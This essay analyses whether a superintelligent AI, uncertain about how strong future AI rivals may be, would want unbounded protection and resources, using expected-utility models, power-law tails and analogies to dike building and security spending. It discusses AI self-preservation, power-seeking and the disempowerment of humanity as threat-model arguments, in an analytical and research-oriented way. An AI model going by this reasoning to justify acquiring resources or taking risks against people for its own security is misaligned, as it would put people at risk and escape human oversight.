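# Heavy-tailed uncertainty about future AI rivals and the demand for security

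## What is the question, and what is needed to answer it?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to want some of the same things along the way, such as survival and resources. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) applied the thesis to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that reasons far better than any human. He argued that even an AI that cares only about what happens inside one small volume of space, say its home planet, would have reason to harvest distant resources. It could use them to build "ever-more robust defenses" around that volume and computers that find better uses for it. This might well continue indefinitely, even if each addition to the defences achieved far less than the one before.

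The argument depends on how little it takes to acquire resources. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself, and a single successful launch could in time settle much of the observable universe, provided nobody lives there already. Resources that take so little to acquire are worth collecting even when they do little good. Bostrom also considered an agent that discounts the future exponentially but can grow only at a polynomial rate because of the speed of light. For such an agent, the present value of distant gains shrinks towards zero, but so does the present value of the resources spent to obtain them, so the comparison is unchanged. A footnote extends the reasoning to an agent that wants only 32 paperclips, provided that acquiring extra resources has no relevant downside.

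Bostrom added the caveat that the agent in these passages is a "singleton", one that faces no significant opposition. Agents that compete with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, and a latecomer may find everything already taken. Bostrom wrote that if a superintelligence is unsure whether other powerful ones exist, strategic considerations complicate its reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend" and may qualify the argument in important ways. It might even suspect that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence. This caveat matters for the example of the defended planet. Natural hazards aside, an agent certain that it will never have a rival has nothing to defend against, so an agent that keeps adding defences is probably in the situation that Bostrom set aside as poorly understood.

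*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has since made the argument without the caveat. It holds that an AI with even one thing worth defending until the end of time would prefer that the universe's resources go into defences, in case distant aliens turn up millions of years from now. It also names a second superintelligence, built by humans, as a potential rival.

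Nobody can know in advance how strong such rivals will be. Let s be the strength of the strongest rival that will ever appear, and let x be the agent's level of protection, scaled so that it stops every rival of strength below x. The agent must choose x without knowing s. Whether the agent ever has enough protection depends on its beliefs about s, what it stands to lose, and what it must give up for protection.

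### Expected utility, and security as a means

The usual theory of choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* describes it, an agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility. For each act, the agent multiplies every outcome's utility by the probability that the act leads to that outcome, then adds up the results. The agent picks the act with the highest total.

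In the encyclopedia's example, a walker thinks rain is 60% likely and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Staying dry with the umbrella in hand is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it yields 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it. Knowing only that an agent would rather be safe than conquered is therefore little help in predicting how much protection it will buy. That depends on how much worse being conquered is, compared with the nuisance of guarding against it.

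An agent may want security only as a means, as a walker wants an umbrella. Bostrom makes the same point about survival. An AI may place no final value on its own existence and still try to survive, because its goals will fare better if it does. For such an agent, protection matters only through its effect on the residual risk, the probability that a rival stronger than x appears. The agent also has no reason to seek protection that gets in the way of its goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI whose only aim is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

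### Bounded and unbounded utility

Most goods matter less the more of them one has, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a rich man, though not a pauper, could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a half-chance of 20,000. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to have diminishing marginal utility in resources. In one of its examples, an AI takes $40 for sure over a half-chance of $100. One utility function in the proposal is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. It gives the certain $40 a utility of 0.330 and the gamble an expected utility of 0.316.

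That function is also bounded above. It reaches 0.63 at a hundred dollars and 0.99995 at a thousand, but it never exceeds 1. Diminishing returns alone do not impose a ceiling. The logarithm of wealth also has diminishing returns, but it rises by the same amount with every doubling of wealth, so it eventually exceeds any number.

The St. Petersburg game, described in the encyclopedia's companion entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), shows the difference. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 2^n dollars if that happens on toss n. Each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected winnings (a half times 2, a quarter times 4, and so on), so the expectation is infinite. A player with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would value the game at only $4. But if the game pays in units of utility instead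 of dollars, its expected utility is infinite, and diminishing returns can no longer make it finite. The philosopher Vann McGee took this kind of problem as a reason to hold that utility ought to be bounded.

For an agent worried about rivals, a lower bound on its utility matters more directly than an upper bound. Suppose the worst any rival can do is take the agent's home planet, which would reduce the agent's utility by 1,000 units. Then the expected loss cannot exceed 1,000, however strong the rivals are. If utility has no lower bound and stronger rivals can always do more harm, heavy-tailed uncertainty can make the expected loss infinite, a result the economist Martin Weitzman called the dismal theorem. A utility function can have an upper bound without a lower one. For example, 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars, never exceeds 1, but it is about −22,000 at a debt of $1,000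 and keeps falling as the debt grows.

### How quickly strong rivals become improbable

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme values. What matters here is how fast the chance that s exceeds x shrinks as x grows. Under an exponential tail, adding a fixed amount to x always divides that chance by the same factor. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The best-known heavy tails are power laws, in which the chance falls as x to the power −a, so that it takes a doubling of x, and not a fixed addition, to divide the chance by a given factor. The number a is the tail exponent, and as Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, puts it, the lower the exponent, the fatter the tail. (Some heavy tails, such as the lognormal's, are not power laws.)

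The table below compares three power laws with an exponential tail. The power laws start at a strength of 1. Under the exponential tail, a rival becomes ten times less likely with every additional 10 units of strength.

| Chance that s exceeds | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tail | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10^100 |
| Power law, a = 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
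| Power law, a = 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Power law, a = 0.5 | about 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 32 |

At a strength of 10, the exponential tail and the power law with a = 1 give the same probability of a rival that strong, and the power law with a = 2 gives a lower one. Beyond a strength of about 29, the exponential tail gives the lowest probability of the four, and by 1,000 such rivals are practically impossible under it. How the tails compare at moderate strengths is therefore a poor guide to how they compare at extreme ones.

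The same figures also give the protection needed to reach a chosen level of risk. To cut the residual risk to one in a million, the agent needs protection of 60 under the exponential tail, 1,000 under the power law with a = 2, 1 million with a = 1, and 1 trillion with a = 0.5.

The exponent a also determines whether s has a finite mean. With a = 2 the mean strength is 2. With a at 1 or below it is infinite, and *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) calls such distributions "extremely heavy-tailed". Each rival's strength is still finite, but if strengths are capped to calculate an average, that average grows without limit as the cap rises. For a = 1, counting every rival stronger than 1,000 as exactly 1,000 gives a mean of about 7.9, and raising the cap to a million gives 14.8. For a = 0.5 the figures are 62 and 1,999. Infinite expected strength does not imply infinite expected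 loss, because the agent that can lose only its planet still has at most 1,000 units at stake.

Taleb illustrates heavy tails by comparing height with wealth. Two people with a combined height of 4.1 metres are most likely each about 2.05 metres tall, but if two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, one of them very probably owns nearly all of it. If rivals' strength is heavy-tailed, it behaves like wealth, and most of the danger comes from the possibility of one enormously strong rival.

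### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Saying that an agent's demand for protection is unbounded can mean that the agent is never perfectly safe, that it would always take more protection if protection were free, or that it would give up anything, or run any risk, to get more. Writers often shift between these claims without noticing, and the answer can differ for each.

Suppose that losing the planet would lower the agent's utility by 1,000 units, that the tail is a power law with a = 1, and that the agent already has protection of 100. Its residual risk is then 1 in 100. More protection would lower that risk, but no finite amount would bring it to zero. The same is true under the exponential tail, since the risk stays above zero as long as the agent sees no upper limit to how strong a rival could be.

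An agent with 100 units of protection and an expected loss of 10 would accept another unit if it were free, because the extra unit would lower the expected loss to about 9.9. The marginal value of protection is the expected loss that one more unit avoids, which here is roughly 0.1. Being less than perfectly safe is not enough to make more protection valuable. If the only possible rivals were one of strength 50 and one that no defence could stop, an agent with protection above 50 would still be in danger, but another unit would not reduce that danger.

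Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model mathematically why agents would take free resources. Their model divides the universe into regions, and an agent's resources determine which actions it can take in each. Extra resources can only add options, so they never leave the agent worse off. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that may need resources at first but causes no lasting loss of them. Solar panels, for example, eventually generate as much energy as was used to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent can add such a plan in a region it does not care about without ending up worse off, so long as the plan uses only resources that its other plans leave idle. They conclude that agents will tend to seize whatever resources are available. But the model supports only the claim about free protection, because the definition of a cheap lunch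 excludes permanent losses and each action leads to one definite next state, which leaves no room for chance.

If getting more protection means giving something else up, the agent has to compare the two. Suppose another unit of protection requires giving up something worth 1. Our agent would accept this at protection of 10, where the unit saves it about 9, but not at protection of 100, where the unit is worth only 0.1 to it. Gallow uses money to make the general point. Being a billionaire would help most people pursue their ends, yet few try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Some reply that a superintelligence could get resources with little sacrifice. Gallow answers that a sacrifice is something an agent does not want, so assuming that the sacrifice is small already assumes something about the AI's desires. Bostrom's example largely escapes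 this objection, since an AI that cares about nothing beyond its own planet gives up very little by using matter from elsewhere, but an AI with most other goals would have something else to do with that matter.

Risk also limits how far the agent should go to get more protection. Suppose the agent has a 99% chance of keeping the planet and could start a war. Winning would raise its protection from 100 to 1,000 and its chance of keeping the planet to 99.9%, but losing the war would mean losing the planet. The war is worth starting only if the chance of defeat is below about 0.9%. Even if victory brought complete safety, the war would not be worth a chance of defeat above 1%, because the agent's chance of losing the planet is only 1% without it. So although this agent is never perfectly safe and always accepts protection that requires no sacrifice or risk, it would take only small risks to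 get more.

Arguments that AI will disempower humanity usually need the claim about sacrifice and risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that showing that agents pursue some power does not show how much they pursue. Most people want to be paid, but far fewer rob banks, and very few seek permanent control over all of humanity. An important exception is the case of an AI so powerful that it could take what humans have with almost no sacrifice or risk. The argument may then need only the claim that the AI wants whatever protection it can get without sacrifice. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI would give up little, but not nothing, by leaving humans alone, and that it would need some reason to give up even that.

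## Why might beliefs about future AI rivals have a heavy tail?

No one has a sample of future AI rivals from which to estimate a tail exponent, so an agent has to derive its beliefs about s from assumptions about how rivals grow, what stops them and how many there are. Some ordinary assumptions lead to a power law, and a few lead to an even heavier tail.

### Growth that stops at a random time

Imagine a rival that starts at strength 1 and grows exponentially at a rate g, so that its strength after t years is e^(gt). Sooner or later something stops it, perhaps a war, a treaty or a technical dead end. If the hazard of stopping is a constant h per year, the chance that growth lasts longer than t years is e^(−ht). The rival needs (ln x)/g years to reach strength x, so the chance that it gets beyond x is

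e^(−h(ln x)/g) = x^(−h/g).

This is a power law with tail exponent a = h/g. The rival's growth time has only an exponential tail, but its strength has a heavy tail because each extra year of growth multiplies strength instead of adding to it.

If a rival doubles its strength every year (g = 0.69) and keeps growing for four years on average (h = 0.25), the exponent is 0.25/0.69, or about 0.36. The rival has about an 8% chance of growing beyond 1,000, which takes ten years, and about a 0.7% chance of growing beyond a million, which takes twenty. The mean of s is infinite, as it is whenever a rival that has just doubled its strength has at least an even chance of doubling it again. If that chance is exactly even, the rival's growth is the St. Petersburg game with doublings in place of coin tosses.

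If rivals start growing twice as fast, the effect on the tail depends on what stops their growth. The chance of a war or treaty in a given year doesn't depend on how fast rivals grow, so h stays the same and a falls by half, to 0.18. The chance of a rival beyond 1,000 then rises from 8% to 29%. But a rival that grows faster runs into technical obstacles sooner. If these obstacles are the only thing that stops growth, h doubles along with g and the exponent a does not change.

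The power law also depends on growth being exponential. If strength is only the cube of the time in years, as it might be for an agent that expands through space at a limited speed, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−h·x^(1/3)), which shrinks more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law. With h at 0.25, the mean strength is 384. If growth accelerates, the tail is heavier than any power law. For example, if the logarithm of strength doubles every year, with an even chance each year that growth stops, the agent must square its protection to halve its residual risk. Forecasters have not settled which kind of growth to expect from AI. In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that people strongly disagree about how far the length of the coding tasks AI can complete will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute (computing power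 adjusted for better algorithms) increases, and that this disagreement can lead to "vastly different predictions".

If an agent is unsure of the exponent a, its overall distribution has a tail as heavy as the heaviest one to which it gives any probability. Suppose it is 90% confident that a = 2 and gives the other 10% to a = 0.5. If a were certainly 2, the chance of a rival stronger than a million would be 1 in a trillion. For this agent it is 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of that comes from a = 0.5, which the agent thinks is probably wrong. The mean of s is also infinite, and would be even if the agent gave a = 0.5 a probability of 1% or 0.001%.

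### A growth rate learned from little data

Weitzman, who named the dismal theorem, derived heavy tails starting from a normal distribution, which has thin tails. In his 2007 paper on climate change, *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, the uncertain quantity Y is the logarithm of the factor by which consumption will grow between now and the distant future. He assumed that Y is normal with a known mean and an unknown standard deviation σ, which people have to estimate from k past observations.

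If σ were known, the mean of e^Y would be e^(μ + σ²/2), where μ is the mean of Y, which is finite for any σ. Since σ is unknown, Weitzman gave it a standard "noninformative" prior, proportional to 1/σ, which favours no particular scale, and updated it on the k observations. The resulting density for σ falls off at large values only as σ to the power −(k+1). Averaging the normal distribution over this density gives Student's t-distribution with k degrees of freedom, which looks much like a normal distribution in the middle but has power-law tails. The mean of e^Y now depends on the average of e^(σ²/2) over the possible values of σ. This term grows faster than any power of σ, while the density shrinks only as a power, so the mean is infinite for any finite number of observations.

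Weitzman worried about the lower tail of Y, where consumption collapses. Student's t-distribution is symmetric, so the same calculation applies to the upper tail, with e^Y as the factor by which a rival's strength grows. The chance that Y exceeds y falls as y^(−k), so the chance that this factor exceeds x falls as (ln x)^(−k), which is eventually slower than any power law.

Suppose a rival's strength typically grows tenfold in a period. In the four periods on record, growth varied around this by a factor of about 1.6, a standard deviation of 0.2 in powers of ten. Growth by a factor of 1,000 would then be ten standard deviations above the mean. If the agent were certain that the standard deviation is 0.2, the chance of growth that large would be about 1 in 10^23. If the agent had only estimated the standard deviation from those four periods, the chance would be about 1 in 3,600.

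With a hundred periods on record, the chance drops to roughly 1 in 20 quadrillion. The mean is still infinite, but only because of possible growth by factors of around 10^200 or more in a single period. If growth is capped at a factor of 10^25, the mean is about 11, close to what it would be if the agent knew σ. With only four periods on record, the same cap leaves a mean of around 10^17. So the argument has much more force for an agent with few observations than for one with many, even though the uncapped mean is infinite for both. There is a similar result in the climate literature. In *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, Conte and Kelly (2021) conclude that learning does not make a fat tail thin, but in one of the models they describe, a few decades of temperature records flatten the tail considerably.

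AI forecasters have closer to four observations than a hundred, so their estimates move a lot. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that one member's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months after the group published its model of AI progress.

### The strongest of many rivals

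An agent has to withstand every rival it meets, so only the strongest matters. Let n be the number of rivals that will ever appear, and let their strengths be independent draws from the same power law with tail exponent a. The chance that all of them stay below x is (1 − x^(−a))^n, and for large x the chance that at least one exceeds it is close to n·x^(−a). The exponent is the same as for a single rival, but the chance of exceeding any extreme level of strength is about n times as high. As the number of rivals goes from 1 to n, the strength of the strongest grows by a factor of n^(1/a), and the agent must multiply its protection by the same factor to keep its residual risk unchanged.

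The table shows the median strength of the strongest rival, the level it has an even chance of exceeding. Under the exponential tail, every additional 10 units of strength again makes a rival ten times less likely.

| Number of rivals | Exponential tail | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 22 | 12 | 145 | 21,000 |
| 10,000 | 42 | 120 | 14,400 | 208 million |

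Having many rivals does not make a thin tail heavy. Under the exponential tail, a hundred times as many rivals adds only about 20 to the strength of the strongest, whereas under the heavy tail with a = 0.5 it multiplies that strength by about 10,000.

The calculation exaggerates the effect if rivals' strengths are not independent. AI developers use similar methods and sometimes take them from each other. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that if an American company soon trains an AI able to replace human AI researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe. If the same obstacle stops a thousand rivals, the strongest of them is no stronger than a single rival would be.

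A heavy tail also makes the strongest rival so far a poor guide to how strong the next record-breaker will be. Conte and Kelly illustrate this with hurricanes. Hurricane Patricia in 2015 had the lowest central pressure on record, 872 hectopascals, but that was only 1.1% below the previous record. The gaps in damage are larger: Katrina did 10% more damage than the second most destructive hurricane since 1980, which in turn did 44% more than the third. Under a power law with a = 1, a rival that breaks the record has a 50% chance of being more than twice as strong as the previous record holder, and with a = 0.5, more than four times as strong.

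### How widely current forecasts differ

The most detailed evidence on how fast AI is now improving comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. It is unclear how well the result applies to work without clear right answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

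Some forecasters expect the acceleration to compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

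In a debate that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

None of these forecasts predicts s, because we can't infer how much protection an AI could overcome from its benchmark score or the date by which it matches human experts. Two people who agree on the date can still disagree about the tail. In the model of growth that stops at a random time, evidence about the pace of progress helps us estimate g, but the exponent depends just as much on h. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is some evidence that h is low for now,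 but to become a million times stronger, a rival has to double its strength about twenty times without stopping.

Wide disagreement is not evidence of a heavy tail either. Conte and Kelly make this point about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Published estimates often leave a sizeable chance of very high values, but so would a thin-tailed distribution with a large variance. They know of no study that has tested which kind of tail those estimates have.

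Surprises are better evidence, though a single one does not prove much. In August 2026, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The group reads METR's report as implying a factor of 1.7. Forecasters who estimate the spread of possible outcomes from a few observations and then treat that estimate as exact should expect surprises like this fairly often.

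Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about whether better AI can keep improving AI research on a fixed stock of computing power, through many orders of magnitude, before the process fizzles out. This matters here because such feedback can produce a heavy tail by itself, as climate science again illustrates. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) uses the formula 1.2/(1 − f) for climate sensitivity, where 1.2°C is the warming without feedback and f is the strength of feedbacks such as melting ice. With f at 0.88, the warming is 10°C. Adding 0.067 to f, to account for the estimated effect of greenhouse gases that warming itself releases, raises it to 22.6°C. Normally distributed uncertainty about f is therefore enough to give the warming a fat tail.

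The same arithmetic applies if each unit of AI progress speeds up research enough to produce f more units. When f is below 1, each initial unit leads to a total of 1/(1 − f) units, which exceeds x only if f is within 1/x of 1. As long as the agent does not rule out values of f just below 1, the probability that the total exceeds x shrinks in proportion to 1/x, which is a power law with a = 1. If f is 1 or more, progress continues until something outside this feedback loop stops it.

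For an agent choosing its protection, the gap between Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% matters less than the shape of the tail. Suppose an intelligence explosion would produce rivals with a = 0.5 and no other rivals matter. An agent that agrees with Kokotajlo then sees 2.5 times as much risk at every level of protection as one that agrees with Erdil, and needs about six times as much protection to reduce its risk to the same level. By comparison, lowering the exponent a from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the protection needed to reduce the risk to one in a million by a factor of a million.

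### Physical limits and diminishing returns

A rival's strength, meaning the level of protection it can overcome, may grow much more slowly than its capability. For example, no amount of intelligence will beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. Suppose capability has a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.5, and strength is the fourth root of capability. To exceed strength x, a rival needs capability above x^4, and the chance of that is (x^4)^(−0.5) = x^(−2). The exponent for strength is therefore 2, so its mean is finite. If strength grows only with the logarithm of capability, so that each tenfold gain in capability adds the same amount of strength, then strength has an exponential tail instead of a power-law tail.

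Diminishing returns have less effect on Weitzman's mechanism. There, the logarithm of growth has a power-law tail, so even if returns are logarithmic, strength has a power-law tail whose exponent is k, the number of observations. With four observations, the tail is heavy but the mean is finite. Returns to capability might instead increase, for example if a small lead in finding software flaws lets a rival disable every defence at once. If strength grows as the square of capability, a tail exponent of 0.5 becomes 0.25. There is no record of conflicts between superintelligent AIs to show whether returns diminish or increase.

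A more certain objection is that matter and energy are finite, so no rival can be stronger than some limit M. Strictly speaking, a tail that ends at M is not heavy, and an agent with protection M would be perfectly safe. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that feedback loops in AI development could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Effective compute is not the same as strength, but the estimate gives some idea of how far away M might be.

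The limit makes the mean of s finite, but when the exponent is low it also determines the mean's value. For a = 0.5, the probability density at strength x is 0.5·x^(−1.5). Multiplying by x and integrating from 1 to M gives √M − 1. Because no rival exceeds M, the mean is this integral divided by 1 − 1/√M, the probability that the original power law gives to strengths up to M, which equals exactly √M. Counting every rival beyond M as having strength M, instead of ruling such rivals out, gives about twice as much. The table compares this mean of √M with the means for higher exponents.

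| Limit M | Mean for a = 2 | Mean for a = 1 | Mean for a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 10^20 | 2 | 46 | 10 billion |
| 10^30 | 2 | 69 | 1 quadrillion |

With a = 2 the limit hardly affects the mean, and with a = 1 it affects it only a little. With a = 0.5, moving the limit from 10^20 to 10^30 multiplies the mean by 100,000 but leaves the median strength at about 4. Nearly all of this mean comes from rivals close to the limit, which the agent knows least about.

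Weitzman anticipated this kind of reply to his result. He wrote that truncating the distribution or bounding utility easily removes the infinity, but leaves a very large number that depends on exactly where the cutoff is, which no one really understands. Conte and Kelly agree that a bound ought to have empirical support, and that any plausible one almost certainly lies outside historical experience. They also describe a case in which the bound made little difference. Costello and colleagues found that society should be willing to give up between 3% and 5% of its consumption to avoid all damage from warming, whether they capped the temperature increase at 20°C or at 50°C. That calculation assumed that 11°C of warming would reduce economic output by only 20%, whereas Weitzman thought that 10–20°C might destroy everything of value. How much the far end of the tail matters thus depends on how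 quickly losses grow along it. For an agent with rivals, it depends on how much more the agent would lose to an enormously strong rival than to one just strong enough to defeat it.

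## How much protection does an agent buy when its possible loss is limited?

Suppose any rival strong enough to defeat the agent would take its home planet, a loss of L, and the agent has nothing else to lose. An enormously strong rival would then do no more harm than one just strong enough to win. The agent has to weigh the chance of losing L against what it gives up for protection.

### The basic model

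The Netherlands faced a problem of this form after the flood of February 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people and rose far higher than any earlier flood on record there. Until then, as TU Delft's *Optimization Example* explains, the Dutch had mostly strengthened their dikes from practical experience, without aiming at a particular level of safety. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, treated dike height as an economic choice. A higher dike costs more, but water is less likely to spill over it. Water levels on the Dutch coast roughly follow an exponential distribution, so each extra metre of dike divides the chance of a flood by roughly the same factor.

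For an agent with rivals, protection x is the height of the dike and s is the highest water that will ever come. The agent chooses x to make this total as small as possible:

L × (chance that s exceeds x) + c·x.

Here c is the utility the agent gives up by putting resources into one unit of protection instead of their next best use, measured in the same units as L. One more unit of protection reduces the agent's expected loss by L times the chance that its strongest rival falls between x and x + 1. The agent keeps buying protection until that reduction drops to c.

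If s has a power-law tail that starts at a strength of 1, the chance that s exceeds x is x^(−a), and the probability density at x is a·x^(−a−1). The agent stops where aL·x^(−a−1) = c, which gives

x* = (aL/c)^(1/(1+a)).

If the chance is instead e^(−x), an exponential tail, the agent stops at x* = ln(L/c). The table shows how much protection the agent buys when L is 1,000,000 and c is 1.

| Tail | Protection bought | Residual risk | Expected loss that remains |
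|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 14 | 0.0001% | 1 |
| Power law, a = 2 | 126 | 0.006% | 63 |
| Power law, a = 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Power law, a = 0.5 | 6,300 | 1.3% | 12,600 |

(Under this exponential tail, each extra unit of strength makes a rival 2.7 times less likely. If it took 10 units to make a rival ten times less likely, as in the earlier tables, the agent would buy 54 units and run a risk of 0.0004%.)

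A heavier tail leads the agent to buy more protection and also to accept more risk. With a = 0.5, it buys about 450 times as much protection as under the exponential tail and is still over 12,000 times as likely to lose everything. It accepts this risk because halving it would require four times as much protection, which means spending another 18,900 to reduce its expected loss by 6,300. Under any power law, the agent's spending on protection equals the exponent a times the expected loss that remains, so with a lower exponent, the remaining expected loss makes up a larger share of its total cost.

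Protection also grows more slowly than the stakes. If L is a thousand times larger, the agent buys 100 times as much protection with a = 0.5, about 32 times as much with a = 1 and 10 times as much with a = 2. Under the exponential tail it buys 7 more units.

### Why an infinite mean does not make the demand infinite

When a is 1 or 0.5, the mean strength of the strongest rival is infinite, yet the agent stops buying protection at 1,000 or 6,300 units, respectively. The mean is infinite because of rivals far too strong for the agent to stop, and they don't affect whether it should buy the next unit because they win either way. The next unit only makes a difference against a rival just above the current level of protection. With a = 1 and protection of 1,000, the chance that the strongest rival's strength lies between 1,000 and 1,001 is about one in a million, which is just enough to justify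 paying 1 to protect a million.

The mean of s has little effect on how much protection this agent buys. If the agent learned that every rival it had imagined as stronger than 10,000 would in fact have a strength of exactly 10,000, the mean would fall from infinity to about 10. The agent would still buy 1,000 units, because complete safety would cost 10,000, while its current total cost of protection plus expected loss is only 2,000. It would also still buy 1,000 units if it learned instead that all those rivals were a trillion times stronger than it had thought.

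Whatever the agent believes about rivals, it never spends more than L on protection, because its expected loss without protection is at most L. It therefore buys at most L/c units, which is one million in this example. An agent that is certain its strongest rival will have a strength of 999,999 comes closest to this limit, since it would buy just enough protection to stop that rival. The agent therefore buys the most when it is confident that its strongest rival will be just weak enough to be worth stopping, and much less when its uncertainty is heavy-tailed.

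A little doubt about the tail can still raise demand considerably. The agent that is 90% confident that a = 2 and assigns the other 10% to a = 0.5 buys about 1,360 units, eleven times what it would buy if certain that a = 2.

These results depend on the loss being the same whichever rival wins. If stronger rivals did more damage, the marginal value of protection would fall more slowly, or not at all.

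### When most rivals are beyond any defence

As the tail gets even heavier, demand rises and then falls. With a = 0.1, the agent buys about 35,000 units, almost the most it would buy under any power law with these stakes, and runs a 35% risk of losing everything. With a = 0.001, it buys only 993 units, about as many as with a = 1, and the risk is 99.3%.

When a is that low, the chance that the strongest rival exceeds a million is 98.6%, so the agent would almost certainly lose its planet even if it spent the planet's full value on defences. The first 993 units are worth buying because they reduce the expected loss by about 6,900. After that, rivals are spread over such an enormous range of strengths that hardly any are likely to be just above the agent's current protection. An agent with these beliefs therefore mostly accepts that it will lose the planet and spends its resources on other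 things while it can.

### Security spending by firms

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, found that firms should sometimes give up in the same way. In their model, a firm holds information that an attacker could breach with probability v, causing a loss of L dollars. The firm can spend z dollars to reduce this probability to S(z, v), and it chooses z to maximise the expected loss avoided minus the money spent, (v − S(z, v))L − z. Gordon and Loeb considered two formulas for S. One, v/(αz + 1)^β, is a power law in which β corresponds to the tail exponent a, and α measures how much protection a dollar buys. The other, v^(αz + 1), falls exponentially as spending rises. Under the exponential formula, with L at $400,000 and α at 0.00001, security is worth paying for only if v is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range the information is already safe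 enough, and above it spending reduces the risk too little to justify the cost.

The paper is best known for showing that, under both formulas, the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without any extra security. With β = 1, the maximum is 25%.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that the 37% limit holds much more generally, whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. This means that the breach probability is log-convex in spending. The share stays constant under an exponential tail and shrinks under a power law, so the limit applies to both.

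To prove this, let u be the ratio of the firm's spending to the expected loss that remains when it stops. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, so the share of the remaining loss that it removes is one divided by that loss. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a share, so the expected loss before any spending was at least e^u times the remaining loss. Since spending is u times the remaining loss, it is at most u·e^(−u) times the original loss. This factor is largest at u = 1, where it equals 1/e.

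Gordon and Loeb assumed that the exponent β is at least 1, but Lelarge's theorem covers every positive exponent, including those that make the mean infinite. For their power-law formula, the largest share of the expected loss that a firm should spend is (a/(1+a))^(1+a). This limit is 30% for a = 2, 25% for a = 1, 19% for a = 0.5 and 7% for a = 0.1, so a heavier tail lowers it. At high stakes the share is usually far below the limit. The agent with a million to lose and a = 0.5 spends only 0.6% of its expected loss.

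Lelarge's condition is plausible if the firm can choose among many independent protections, because it will first buy the ones that reduce risk most per dollar. But the condition can fail when a finite sum b buys complete safety. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considered such cases, with the risk falling as (1 − z/b)^k. If b is about equal to the expected loss, the best level of spending approaches 50% of that loss as k approaches 2, and 100% as k approaches 1. Each dollar closer to complete safety removes a larger share of the remaining risk. For an agent with rivals, this corresponds to a known maximum on the rivals' strength, not far above what the agent has the resources to stop, which is the opposite of a heavy tail.

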